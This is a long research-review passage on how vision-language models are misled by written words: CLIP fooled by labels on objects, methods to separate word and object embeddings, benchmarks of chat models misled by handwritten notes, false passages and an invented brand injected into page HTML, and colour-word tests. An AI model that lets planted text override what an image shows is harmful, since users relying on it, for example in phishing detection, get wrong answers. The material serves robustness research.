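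Now suppose that the written word also pulls the photograph towards pictures of iPods, to (0.6, 1.5). The forgetting projection still gives "apple", but it would fail if the note pulled the photograph by more than 1 along the first axis. If CLIP also used the second number to tell apples from pears, the projection would remove that difference along with the writing.

### What the projections gained and lost

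The table shows how four versions of the model performed on the researchers' validation set. The last column gives results for a forgetting matrix trained without the orthogonality term.

| Task | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell | Forget, not orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| Name the object with a word added | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
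| Match a real word to its typed form | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| Match a nonsense word to its typed form | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Match a photograph with a real word to a picture of that word | 98.9% | 99.6% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

CLIP reads better once the object directions are gone. Interference therefore runs both ways, and the picture also makes the word harder to recover.

To see how many directions spelling needs, Materzyńska and colleagues varied the length of the shortened embedding from 32 to 512 numbers. Accuracy on nonsense strings was highest at 64, an eighth of the full embedding. At 512, where an orthogonal matrix only rotates the space, the score was almost the same as CLIP's. A length of 64 suits computer-drawn words better than real lettering. On IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs, the 64-number version scored 64.6% when choosing among 1,000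 words, compared with 67.7% for 128 numbers and 69.4% for the full embedding.

The forgetting matrix worked best when it mapped embeddings to 256 dimensions. On 180 photographs, each showing one of 20 objects with one of eight misleading words attached, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, although it was trained without photographs of real notes. It also reduced the lettering in images generated with CLIP's guidance.

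Without the orthogonality term, the matrix removed information about written words even more thoroughly, but most of the ability to recognise objects was lost too. A matrix that can stretch directions can satisfy the training objective by damaging the representation, so the orthogonal version gives better evidence about CLIP itself.

The forgetting matrix lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by about six points. Part of that loss may come from halving the embedding, since Materzyńska and colleagues don't report results for a matrix of the same size trained without the requirement to discard writing. The loss was much larger on other datasets. In a comparison for a later paper on mirrored images, the matrix lowered average accuracy on ten clean datasets from 61.6% to 49.5%, and accuracy at recognizing dishes from 84.1% to 55.0%. Even when the food photographs carried misleading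 words, CLIP did worse with the matrix (43.4%) than without it (57.2%). Materzyńska and colleagues had trained the matrix on ImageNet's categories, which put little pressure on it to keep the details that distinguish one dish from another.

### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

That later paper, *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), separates words from objects without training. Its method, MirrorCLIP, encodes an image and its mirror image and compares the two embeddings, because mirroring makes words hard to read but leaves objects recognizable.

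On ten ordinary datasets, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image averaged 0.985. Adding words to the images lowered the average to 0.823. Cosine similarity is a sum of products, one for each position in the two embeddings, so a position lowers the similarity when its value changes sign after mirroring. MirrorCLIP assigns those positions to a *textual mask* and the rest to a *visual mask*. The textual mask covered 6.8% of positions on clean images and 24.3% on images with added words.

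Simply deleting the textual positions works poorly, because the remaining ones also contain information about the words. MirrorCLIP therefore combines the embedding X with the mirrored embedding X′:

visual features = X′ + X ⊙ Mᵥ

textual features = X ⊙ Mₜ + (X − X′) ⊙ Mᵥ

Mᵥ is 1 at visual positions and 0 elsewhere, and Mₜ is the reverse. Suppose an image has the invented embedding X = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and its mirror image has X′ = (0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3). Only the third number changes sign, so only the third position is textual. The visual features are (1.0, −0.5, −0.1, 0.7), which strengthen what mirroring left mostly unchanged. The textual features are (0, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1), which contain mainly what changed.

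Across 13 datasets with misleading words, MirrorCLIP's visual features raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 37.6% to 54.4%, while accuracy on the clean datasets barely changed, from 61.6% to 62.0%. On three collections of real notes, average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 68.7%, compared with 63.6% for the forgetting matrix. The matrix did better on its original 180 photographs, scoring 77.8%. MirrorCLIP probably scored 73.9% on them, though the paper's table lists that figure under another collection. The table gives 67.27% for the 180 photographs, but no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives that percentage.

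Most of the benefit comes from the mirroring, and the masks add little. The mirrored picture's embedding alone scored 56.0% on the same 13 datasets, slightly better than the full method. The masks are meant to protect against writing that is already mirrored, which a second mirroring would make readable. On such images, the mirrored embedding alone scored 37.6% and MirrorCLIP 50.3%, but unedited CLIP did best with 56.0% because it doesn't recognize the mirrored words.

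Some palindromes look the same in a mirror, which makes them a natural test for MirrorCLIP. It improved accuracy by only 5.3 points on images with symmetrical words such as "noon" and "mom", compared with 13.9 points for palindromes such as "did", which becomes "bib" when mirrored. Accuracy after the correction was similar, at 57.7% for the symmetrical words and 59.7% for the others. The gain was smaller for the five symmetrical words largely because they had misled CLIP less to begin with.

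Comparing the deletion of positions with the full formula gives better evidence about the embedding. Deleting only the textual positions reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming the written word in photographs of real notes from 36.4% to 23.2%. The visual features from the full formula reduced it to 5.3%. So words are spread across positions that also describe the object, rather than stored in a particular set of the 512 numbers. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't fully separate words from objects.

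### Where the word and the thing meet

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) repeated the playground test at every layer. They trained a simple classifier to recognise categories from photographs and tested it on pictures of the category names, then did the reverse. In a CLIP-style model with about a billion parameters, object recognition started to improve steeply about 40% of the way through the network and word recognition at about 60%. Classifiers trained on photographs worked on words, and vice versa, only in the last tenth of the network.

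The match in those final layers reflects more than similar spelling. For 90 categories, the researchers compared the right word with one that differs by a single letter, such as "horse" and "house". In early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about equally close to both words, but in the deepest layers it was closer to the right one. This fits Wang and Ma's finding that models separate words clearly by meaning only in the final block.

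CLIP's representations of written words and pictures converge only late in the network, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Karki and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Lemesle and colleagues, which concluded that the two kinds of representation do not share meaning. That can look true for most of the network. Karki and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Park and colleagues that the ability to read text appears abruptly during training, while the link between words and their meanings develops more gradually.

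Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, measured how much the representations of written words and objects overlap for 200 ImageNet categories, using the class token after the final layer but before the projection into the embedding. They wrote each category's name on 96 photographs and subtracted the representations of the same photographs with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. A name's *word direction* is the average of these differences, minus the average for all the names. An object's direction is the average representation of its photographs, minus the average for all categories.

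In a base-sized CLIP, the average cosine between a name's direction and its object's direction was 0.237. A cosine of 1 would mean that written "tiger" and pictured tigers move the representation in the same direction, and 0 that they are unrelated. Since 0.237² is about 0.06, only about 6% of the squared length of a typical word direction lies along its object's direction. Most of what a word adds can therefore be removed without changing the representation along the object's own direction, though it may overlap with the directions of other objects or with finer visual details. The small overlap between a name and its object is still quite specific: for 85.5% of the names, the right object's direction was among the ten closest of 1,000.

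Captions aren't necessary for this overlap. DINOv3-H, a model trained on images alone, had a cosine of 0.234. The photographs may have contained the names of the objects in them, but excluding every image with detected text lowered the cosine only to 0.230. Most of the other image-only models showed no overlap, including some with over a billion parameters. Gjølbye and colleagues don't know why DINOv3-H differs, but they suggest it could have learned associations from text in its training images, including text near the objects it names. This qualifies the evidence that models learn to read from captions, since at a sufficient scale they seem able to learn some of this from signs and labels.

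One model can also be better than another at matching written words by spelling but worse at matching them by meaning. A country's capital was among the country's ten nearest written words for 18% of countries in SigLIP 2 and 60% in DINOv3-H. But SigLIP 2 found the singular or plural partner of every word tested, compared with 81% for DINOv3-H. This supports the idea that spelling is a distinct ability, though the models also differ in size and training data.

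### Text directions inside chat models

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for similar directions in the language models of five chat models. They took images with text in them, such as signs and labels, and made copies with the text painted out. For each layer, they computed the difference between the activations for the two versions and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. They then removed the top N directions from every activation h:

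h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction accounted for 72.9% of the variance in layer 17. Painting out random regions without text gave a first direction that accounted for only 12.3%, and removing that direction barely changed reading accuracy. Removing the text directions also reduced reading accuracy on two datasets that Steinberg and Gal had not used to find them. A single direction probably can't specify which word is present, so the first text direction may largely represent the presence of writing.

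Removing five directions in layers 17 to 19 of that model cut reading accuracy by 56 points. Accuracy rose by 4 points on counting and 1 point on general questions about photographs, but fell by 2 points on spatial reasoning. The researchers chose this combination after trying 14, so the small gains may be partly luck. The same edit in the 8-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy on the general questions by 14 points.

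In InternVL3.5-4B, removing one direction in layer 2 lowered the reading score by 68 points, but spatial reasoning also fell, from 69% to 25%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that this model's design ties reading to general vision. Their control run suggests a narrower conclusion, that reading was hard to separate in an early layer and fairly easy to separate later on. Removing five directions in layers 19 to 22 lowered the reading score by 73 points, while the other three scores changed by less than 4.

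### What "separable" means here

A linear operation on CLIP's embeddings can remove much of a written word's influence while keeping most of the information about the object. Words and objects are therefore separable but not independent, since some of the word's influence remains and some information about the object is lost.

The difference is visible in the general formula for deleting a set of directions, which *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses to remove information about protected attributes from embeddings:

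x′ = x(I − UᵀU)

The rows of U are the directions to delete. The method finds them in rounds and can continue until a newly trained classifier does no better than chance at recovering the attribute. According to the paper, stopping early leaves traces of the attribute, while deleting more directions can also remove useful information that overlaps with it.

The forgetting matrix left some of the writing in the embedding. Photographs with an added word still matched the picture of that word 9.1% of the time, out of more than 20,000 candidates. A new classifier trained on the projected embeddings might have recovered more, but Materzyńska and colleagues didn't train one. The matrix also lowered accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet and 29 on photographs of food.

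Later methods reduce clean accuracy much less, but they don't remove directions from the finished embedding. MirrorCLIP needs a second image, in which the word is already hard to read. In a November 2026 study, Liu and colleagues edited attention heads before information about the word reached the class token. Averaged over five CLIP models, this raised accuracy on Materzyńska's 180 photographs from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Editing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.2 points, but raised accuracy on the photographs only to 76.8%. These results show that CLIP doesn't need the word to recognise the object, but not that word and object occupy independent directions in the final embedding.

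Separability also depends on what the word competes with. Teker and colleagues found that directions for colour words in CLIP are stronger and easier to separate than those for ink colours, so removing a word may leave too weak a signal to identify the ink. Writing also helps identify some objects, so a projection that deletes all lettering would make it harder to tell apart two brands of soup whose tins differ only in their labels.

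## How chat models decide between words and pictures

Although a chat model keeps separate vectors for different parts of a picture, it may still call a clock a taxi because a note beside the clock has "taxi" written on it. The mistake can arise at two points, which need different remedies.

### Two places where the word can win

The written word can override the object inside the image encoder. The encoder's layers pass information between patches, so its output vectors for the patches that show the clock may also contain information about the nearby word "taxi". If that information is strong enough to obscure whatever identified the clock, the language model cannot recover the object.

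The written word can also override the picture in the language model. Here the vectors represent both the clock and the note well enough, but the language model uses those for the note when it should use those for the clock. Training on documents and screenshots could explain this, since the writing in them usually contains the answer.

Experiments can show whether the error arises in the encoder or after it. If two chat models share an encoder and only one of them names the clock, the encoder's output must contain enough information to name it. A linear probe trained on that output would test more directly whether the object can still be identified from it. The cleanest test would run each photograph twice, once with the writing visible and once with it covered, and then swap some of the patch vectors between runs. If replacing the clock's vectors in the visible-writing run with those from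 the covered run restored the right answer, the word had affected those vectors inside the encoder. If replacing only the note's vectors restored it, the clock's vectors already contained enough information for the right answer.

### Chat models and handwritten notes

Westerhoff and colleagues build on two studies from 2024 that used digitally added text. Qraitem and colleagues had chat models propose the misleading labels themselves, and the models' own suggestions then misled them. Cheng and colleagues varied the size, colour, opacity and position of the text, and found that larger text did more damage. They concluded that the image encoders were working properly and that the fault lay in how chat models connect vision to language. (A note can also contain an order, such as one to ignore the user, but obeying instructions written in an image is a different problem from misjudging what the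 image shows.)

SCAM's photographs partly test that conclusion. The table gives the share of objects each chat model named correctly when it had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

| Chat model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
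| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The four LLaVA models use the same OpenAI encoder. With the notes visible, the 34B model was right on about 986 of the 1,162 photographs and LLaVA-Llama 3 on about 459, so the larger model got at least 527 photographs right that the smaller one got wrong. A few may be lucky guesses, and later training may have changed the encoder somewhat in either model. Even so, for a large part of the collection, the encoder evidently passed on enough information to identify the object, and the smaller model failed to use it.

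Westerhoff and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the language model and replacing the encoder. They trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with an encoder called CLIPA, which has a similar architecture to OpenAI's but different training data. Used as a classifier, CLIPA names 75% of the objects beside handwritten notes, against 34% for OpenAI's encoder. But the chat model trained with CLIPA named only 45.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 54.7% for the original, and its accuracy fell by about as much relative to the covered photographs (44 points against 42). It also did slightly worse on ordinary benchmarks, so the training may have suited OpenAI's encoder better. They did no tuning and used only one small language model.

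An encoder's resistance as a classifier may not predict the chat model's resistance, because the classifier uses the class token while the language model works from the patches. That would also explain why editing the attention heads that bring words into CLIP's class token helped classifiers a great deal but chat models hardly at all. There is some evidence the other way. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Malik and colleagues, in which an encoder trained to withstand tiny pixel changes made LLaVA more resistant to several kinds of attack, including misleading text. However, encoders trained that way did badly on labelled objects when Jia and colleagues tested them as classifiers, so here too the encoder's results as a classifier did not predict the chat model's.

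Larger models tend to resist misleading text better, but Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than LLaVA 34B. The larger models' resistance doesn't come from poor reading, since LLaVA 34B scored 69% on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in pictures, compared with 64% to 65% for the 7B versions. Among classifiers, by contrast, models that had never learned to read were the hardest to mislead. However, Westerhoff and colleagues note that Kimura and colleagues (2024) found that chat models that read better were more susceptible.

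Digital text is a less faithful stand-in for handwritten notes with chat models than with classifiers, even though average accuracy looks similar for both kinds of text. Among classifiers, the digital word caused an error in 95% of the cases where the handwritten one did. Among chat models, it did so in only 62%, and handwritten words caused slightly more errors on average (325 photographs against 297).

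The best models make few mistakes on this test. GPT-4o chose wrongly for 37 photographs with the writing visible and 6 with it covered. For Claude Sonnet 4 the counts were 103 and 8. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several generations of models since, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the current ones fail. Newer models may not make fewer mistakes, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out a year after GPT-4o and made nearly three times as many. A model that rarely fails in a two-way choice may also fail more often in a long description or a robot's plan. A benchmark of 47 models uses colour words instead of labelled objects.

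### When the misleading text is typed

A typed passage bypasses the image encoder. If a chat model answers correctly from the picture alone but switches to a false answer when a passage accompanies it, the error must therefore arise in the language model.

For their questions about photographs, documents and mathematical problems, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write the matching and contradicting passages in similar wording. They took the unrelated passages from Wikipedia. The prompt included a warning that the text might be irrelevant or inaccurate.

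The text preference ratio covers only questions on which the passage and the picture lead the model to different answers. A high ratio is good when the passage is correct, because the model has usually misread the picture in those cases, and a low ratio is good when the passage is false. The table gives the results for everyday photographs.

| Model | Ratio, correct passage | Ratio, false passage | Ratio, unrelated passage | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy, false passage |
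|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 50% | 10% | 1% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 27% | 2% | 78% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13% | 29% | 1% | 86% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 52% | 4% | 70% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B | 88% | 59% | 9% | 76% | 49% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 79% | 68% | 3% | 83% | 43% |
| Phi-3.5 | 80% | 74% | 2% | 76% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 86% | 74% | 3% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 83% | 14% | 51% | 26% |
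| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 86% | 86% | 5% | 79% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed correct passages far more often than false ones. The smallest LLaVA-NeXT followed both equally often, which fits the phrase "blind faith". But all the models mostly ignored unrelated passages, so none of them relied much on text simply because it was there.

False passages lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 35 points, although the ratio makes the model look resistant to them. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the picture-only answer nor the passage-only answer, and Qwen2-VL probably gave many of those. Some of them may differ only in wording, because Deng and colleagues required an exact match. For this model, accuracy better measures the effect of the false passages.

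How often a model followed false text also depended on the material. On scanned documents, Claude Sonnet followed the false passage 3% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 7B did so 88% of the time. On mathematical problems with diagrams, even GPT-4o followed it 49% of the time and Claude Sonnet 29%. Those two models also had their lowest accuracy on these problems when given only the picture, scoring below 60%.

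A fourth task shows how this could cause harm. The models had to identify a web page's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, a step in detecting phishing sites. Deng and colleagues inserted sentences naming an invented brand, "MobrisPremier", into the HTML. Molmo's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet's did not fall.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from training, because developers train language models on far more text than image–text pairs. They support this with a mathematical bound on a model's expected errors. With N text-only examples and M image–text examples, the bound for text-only inputs contains the term

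M / (N + M) · ε

and the bound for image–text inputs contains

N / (N + M) · ε

where ε is the largest gap between the errors that any permitted model makes on the two kinds of input. If N is much greater than M, the image–text bound is looser. This is weak support, because an upper bound on errors doesn't show that the errors are actually large. And a model that makes many mistakes with images need not side with the text when the two disagree.

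### A rule for combining the two sources

A preference for text could mean that a model gives text too much weight, or only that the passage was the clearer source. Barua and colleagues try to separate the two. They measure a model's preference between the passage's answer and the picture's answer as log-odds:

s = log [ P(passage's answer) / P(picture's answer) ]

A score of zero is a tie, a positive score favours the passage, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They take this measurement four times for each question, giving the model

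- the question alone, which yields π₀, the preference it starts with
- the question and the passage (s_T)
- the question and the picture (s_V)
- the question with both (s_J)

The evidence that each source supplies is the amount by which it moves the model away from its starting preference:

e_T = s_T − π₀

e_V = s_V − π₀

By Bayes' rule, a reasoner who treats the passage and the picture as independent pieces of evidence should simply add the two to the starting preference. Barua and colleagues allow for bias by giving each source a weight:

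s_J = π₀ + β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V

The evidence differs from question to question, but the two weights, β_T for text and β_V for vision, are constant for a given model and type of material. Their ratio, β_T / β_V, shows whether the model weights text more or less heavily than vision.

Qwen3.5-4B answering questions about real-world scenes makes a good example. With an intact picture and passage, its average starting preference was −0.102, the passage supplied evidence of 4.768, and the picture supplied −1.653 (negative because it points to the other answer). The fitted weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for vision. Together they give

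s_J = −0.102 + 0.477 × 4.768 − 0.707 × 1.653 = −0.10 + 2.27 − 1.17 = 1.00

The odds are therefore 2.7 to 1 in favour of the passage, or 73%. The model weighted each unit of visual evidence about one and a half times as heavily as a unit of textual evidence, but it still followed the text because the passage supplied nearly three times as much evidence. If both weights had been 1, the score would have been 3.01 and the odds in favour of the passage would have been 20 to 1. Under the fitted weights, the picture's evidence would have had to be about −3.1, instead of −1.65, for the model to follow the picture.

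On scanned documents, the picture supplied about that much (−3.03). With the weights for that material, the same sum comes to 0.05, almost a tie, and in the experiment the model leaned slightly towards the picture. Its bias towards vision was about the same on both kinds of material, so its answers changed mostly because the evidence differed.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on questions where they had damaged at most one source, then predicted the model's preferences on new questions where they had damaged both. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the four main models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rival rule, in which the model follows only the source that makes it more confident, explained 45% to 61%. Fixing both weights at 1 also did clearly worse. Adding a term for interaction between the two sources improved the fit by at most 0.1 percentage points, which supports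 the assumption that they combine by addition.

Weights from the first experiment also predicted preferences under other kinds of damage, almost as well as freshly fitted weights did. In a second experiment, Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring the picture, and made the passage vaguer instead of replacing its words. For example, a passage that had named a ski brand would now mention only lettering "that looks like the start of Rossignol".

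In all four models and on all three kinds of material, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture. This is partly because of the test's design, since the passage states its answer outright and the model has to work out the picture's. The models also read the pictures less reliably than the passages. Given only the picture, they leaned towards the answer it was meant to support on 69% to 91% of the questions, compared with at least 92% when given only the passage. If the picture alone did not convince a model, then the model is not overriding the picture when it follows the text.

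The weights varied by model. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash favoured vision on every kind of material. Gemma 3 4B was close to even or modestly favoured text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B leaned further towards text, with text-to-vision ratios of up to 1.45. The ratio was close to 1 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 0.8 to 0.9 in Gemma 3 12B. The larger model in each of these two families therefore gave vision more weight than the smaller one did, which may partly explain why the larger LLaVA models resist text better.

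The rule describes what the models do without explaining where the weights come from. Barua and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters. They scored fixed candidate answers instead of letting the models write freely, although the models' choices after reasoning agreed with these scores 75% to 82% of the time. Nearly all the weights were below 1, as if the models discounted both sources. This is probably due in part to measurement noise, which makes fitted weights look smaller than they are. When the researchers fitted averages over many questions instead of single questions, the weights for the worked example rose to 0.58 for text and 0.92 for vision, but their ratio barely changed.

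### How far models depart from ideal weighing

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) used nearly the same equation in a separate test and corrected the weights for measurement noise. Their ideal observer gives each source a weight of 1. They tested four open models on 2,000 questions about photographs, in which a "retrieved document" contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a different animal.

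Basavaraj and Chandel also accounted for a model's preference for particular answers, which most conflict tests do not control for. If a photograph shows a cat, the document mentions a dog, and the model answers "dog", it may have followed the document, or it may just tend to say "dog". They therefore paired each question with its reverse, in this case a photograph of a dog with a document that mentions a cat. Across the two questions, a model that follows the text answers "dog" and then "cat", one that follows the picture answers "cat" and then "dog", and one that prefers either concept gives the same answer both times.

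| Model | Weight on picture | Weight on text | Followed text in both | Followed picture in both | Same concept in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

Between 28% and 41% of the pairs show a preference for a concept. A test with each question asked in only one direction would have counted half of those answers as following the text. The remaining differences between models agree with the fitted weights. The two LLaVA models give more weight to text, and InternVL3 gives more weight to the picture. Qwen2-VL's ratio of 0.94 is close to what Barua and colleagues found for its successor of the same size, which is reassuring because the two groups used different pictures and passages.

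Basavaraj and Chandel also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer closed model, on 500 of the questions. Its accuracy was 96.8% when the document was correct. When the document contradicted the picture, accuracy fell to 60.2%, and the model gave the document's false answer 33.8% of the time. They couldn't calculate its weights because Google's interface doesn't provide the probabilities. Still, the result shows that typed text can mislead a recent commercial model on simple questions about photographs.

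Correct answers that a model abandons when the document changes have been called an illusion of grounding, meaning that the model never took them from the picture. That reading is too strong for some cases, because a model could use both the picture and the document when they agree and still switch its answer when one of them changes to support a different one.

Following the document can be right. Basavaraj and Chandel tried using the picture-only answer whenever it differed from the answer given with the document. This raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points when the document contradicted the picture, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the document was right and the picture was heavily blurred.

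### The order of the evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* that a passage's position in the prompt matters, though the rule treats it as the same evidence wherever it appears. They told three open models to answer from the image, then gave them the image and a false description, followed by the question. They varied only the order of the image and the description.

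All three models relied on the picture more when it came after the text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the picture's answer on 28% of one set of questions when the picture came first and 45% when it came second. On another set, Idefics3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, went from 67% to 95%. The gains ranged from 12 to 28 points across the three models and two sets. When the description was unrelated to the picture, the order changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so order matters mainly when the two sources conflict. Three speech models showed the same order effect with recordings and false transcripts. Telling the vision models to prioritise the picture in a conflict did not remove the effect.

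This contradicts Deng and colleagues, who found that Phi-3.5 relied more on the text when the text came before the picture. Li and colleagues repeated that experiment and got the same result with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where moving the picture to the end lowered the share of correct answers from 43% to 29%. But in that design, the text block that swaps places with the picture also contains the task instructions and the warning. Li and colleagues then kept those at the start, so that only the evidence changed places with the picture. On the 807 questions the model could answer from either source alone, moving the picture to the end raised the share of picture-based answers by 9.5 points, whereas it had lowered the share by 28.6 points in the original arrangement. The earlier conclusion about order therefore seems to depend on where the instructions were placed.

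This order effect also makes the fitted weights harder to interpret. Barua and colleagues always put the picture before the passage, and so did Basavaraj and Chandel, so a weight that appears to measure a model's preference for text may partly measure its preference for whatever came last. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Li and colleagues measured the effect of swapping the order as 0.65 on one set of questions and 1.07 on the other, in the same log-odds units. If Qwen3.5-4B shifted by the larger amount, its average preference for the passage in the worked example, a score of 1.00, would disappear. Nobody has measured that shift for Qwen3.5-4B, but refitting the weights with the order reversed would show how much of the bias comes from the medium and how much from the position.

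The cause of the effect is still unclear. Swapping a true and a false description without any picture had effects in both directions, so the cause isn't a general preference for the latest text. Putting up to 256 meaningless tokens between the picture and the description usually enlarged the effect, but shrank it in one case.

### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Better weighing of evidence won't fix an error that occurs because the model never attended to the relevant part of the picture. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined where the language models inside several chat models direct their attention while answering questions about pictures. The study used a dataset in which people had marked the region that contains the answer.

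Early layers attended mostly to the question's text. Later layers attended more to the picture, though each image token still received less attention than each text token. Their attention to the picture was concentrated on small areas, which usually matched the marked region even when the final answer was wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right part of a picture but apparently supplied a product name from its training, where "Logitech" often appears near "nano receiver". The researchers conclude that many errors happen after the model has found the evidence.

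They then used the models' own attention to highlight those regions in the picture and asked the question again, which improved accuracy in all four model families they tested. This is better evidence than the attention maps alone, because a model can attend to a small serial number and still misread it. The improvement suggests that at least some of the information was available and that the model had made too little use of it.

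Basavaraj and Chandel measured attention during actual conflicts. In three of their four models, the share of attention on the picture rose slightly when the document was false, mostly in the last third of the layers. Each model tended to put less attention on the picture when its answer followed the text. This share alone predicted which source the model had followed with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.77, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

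Attention on the right region would be less informative for a labelled object than in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, where the questions have no misleading note beside the answer. If a model attended to both the clock and the word "taxi", exchanging the patch vectors could show which one decided the answer, but an attention map could not.

### Whether the rule holds for words inside the picture

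Barua and colleagues tested only typed passages, but their method would also work for notes if SCAM added pictures of each note without the object. Those pictures would supply the evidence from the word, SCAM's covered photographs would supply the evidence from the object, and the original photographs would supply the combined preference. If a weighted sum of the word and object evidence predicted the answers to the original photographs, the language model would probably be handling a note much as it handles a passage.

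The rule will probably fit less well when the words are on a note in the picture. It assumes that the two sources are independent evidence, which is plausible when one arrives as pixels and the other as typed text. But a note and a clock in the same picture pass through the same encoder, where their patches exchange information before reaching the language model. If the word changed the clock's vectors there, their combined effect would differ from the sum of their separate effects. An interaction term that improved predictions for notes but not for typed text would therefore suggest that the interaction happens in the encoder.

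Notes also differ from the passages in these experiments, which answer the question directly, for example by stating that the sky is grey. A sticky note that reads "taxi" doesn't assert that the clock is a taxi, and a careful reader would treat it as almost no evidence about the clock. GPT-4o behaved roughly like such a reader. Handwritten notes lowered its accuracy by about 3 points and false passages about everyday photographs lowered it by 8, though the questions were different. The small LLaVA models did not behave this way, since a bare word lowered their accuracy by about 40 points.

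The LLaVA family allows a closer comparison because LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA 1.6. The preference for false passages fell from 86% in the 7B model to 74% in the 13B model, but accuracy on the handwritten notes stayed at 58%. Both measures improved in the 34B model. Resisting false passages and resisting handwritten notes are evidently related but different skills, although the 7B and 13B models may also differ in ways other than size.

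Some findings about typed passages cannot apply to notes within a picture. A developer can reduce a passage's influence by placing it before the picture. A note is part of the picture it contradicts, so the developer can only change where its patches fall in the sequence, for instance by moving the note from the top of the photograph to the bottom.

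## Colour-word tests on vision-language models

A colour word and its ink occupy the same pixels, so a model can't avoid the word by using another part of the picture. Published results vary widely on how much this matters. CLIP follows the written word nearly every time, while just over forty chat models lose about four points of accuracy on average. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 91% to 15% as the number of words in the image grows. Much of this variation comes from differences in test design.

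### CLIP and a single colour word

Teker and colleagues printed ten colour words in ten inks on a white background, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. CLIP (a ViT-B/32) classified each image twice. In one pass the ten candidate captions described the writing, such as "The text says RED", and in the other they described the ink, such as "The text is written in red color". The researchers scored the two passes separately, so a model could get both the word and the ink right.

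On the incongruent images, CLIP picked the right caption for the ink colour only 20% of the time, but the right caption for the written word 97.8% of the time. SigLIP 2 scored 100% on the word and 5.6% on the ink, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten captions. The result doesn't depend on the plain white background, since CLIP still scored 99.5% on the word and 15.9% on the ink across 23,338 images that varied in background texture, tone and brightness. The result also agrees with Arias and colleagues' test of a CLIP model with a different kind of image encoder.

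CLIP shifts gradually towards the ink colour as the word gets harder to read. In one comparison, 87.8% of high-contrast incongruent images were closer to their word than to their ink colour, compared with 67.8% of low-contrast ones. When the letters had the same colour as the background, every image was closer to its ink colour, but such an image is presumably just a coloured square. Low contrast seemed to help SigLIP 2 as well, but every percentage in that test is a multiple of one ninth, so it may rest on very few images.

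With scrambled colour words such as GRIV, CLIP identified the ink colour correctly on 78% of the images. This figure excludes another 9.8% where CLIP was also correct, but the ink matched the colour that the scrambled word resembled. Including them brings the total to nearly 88%, so CLIP can see the colour of thin letters well enough.

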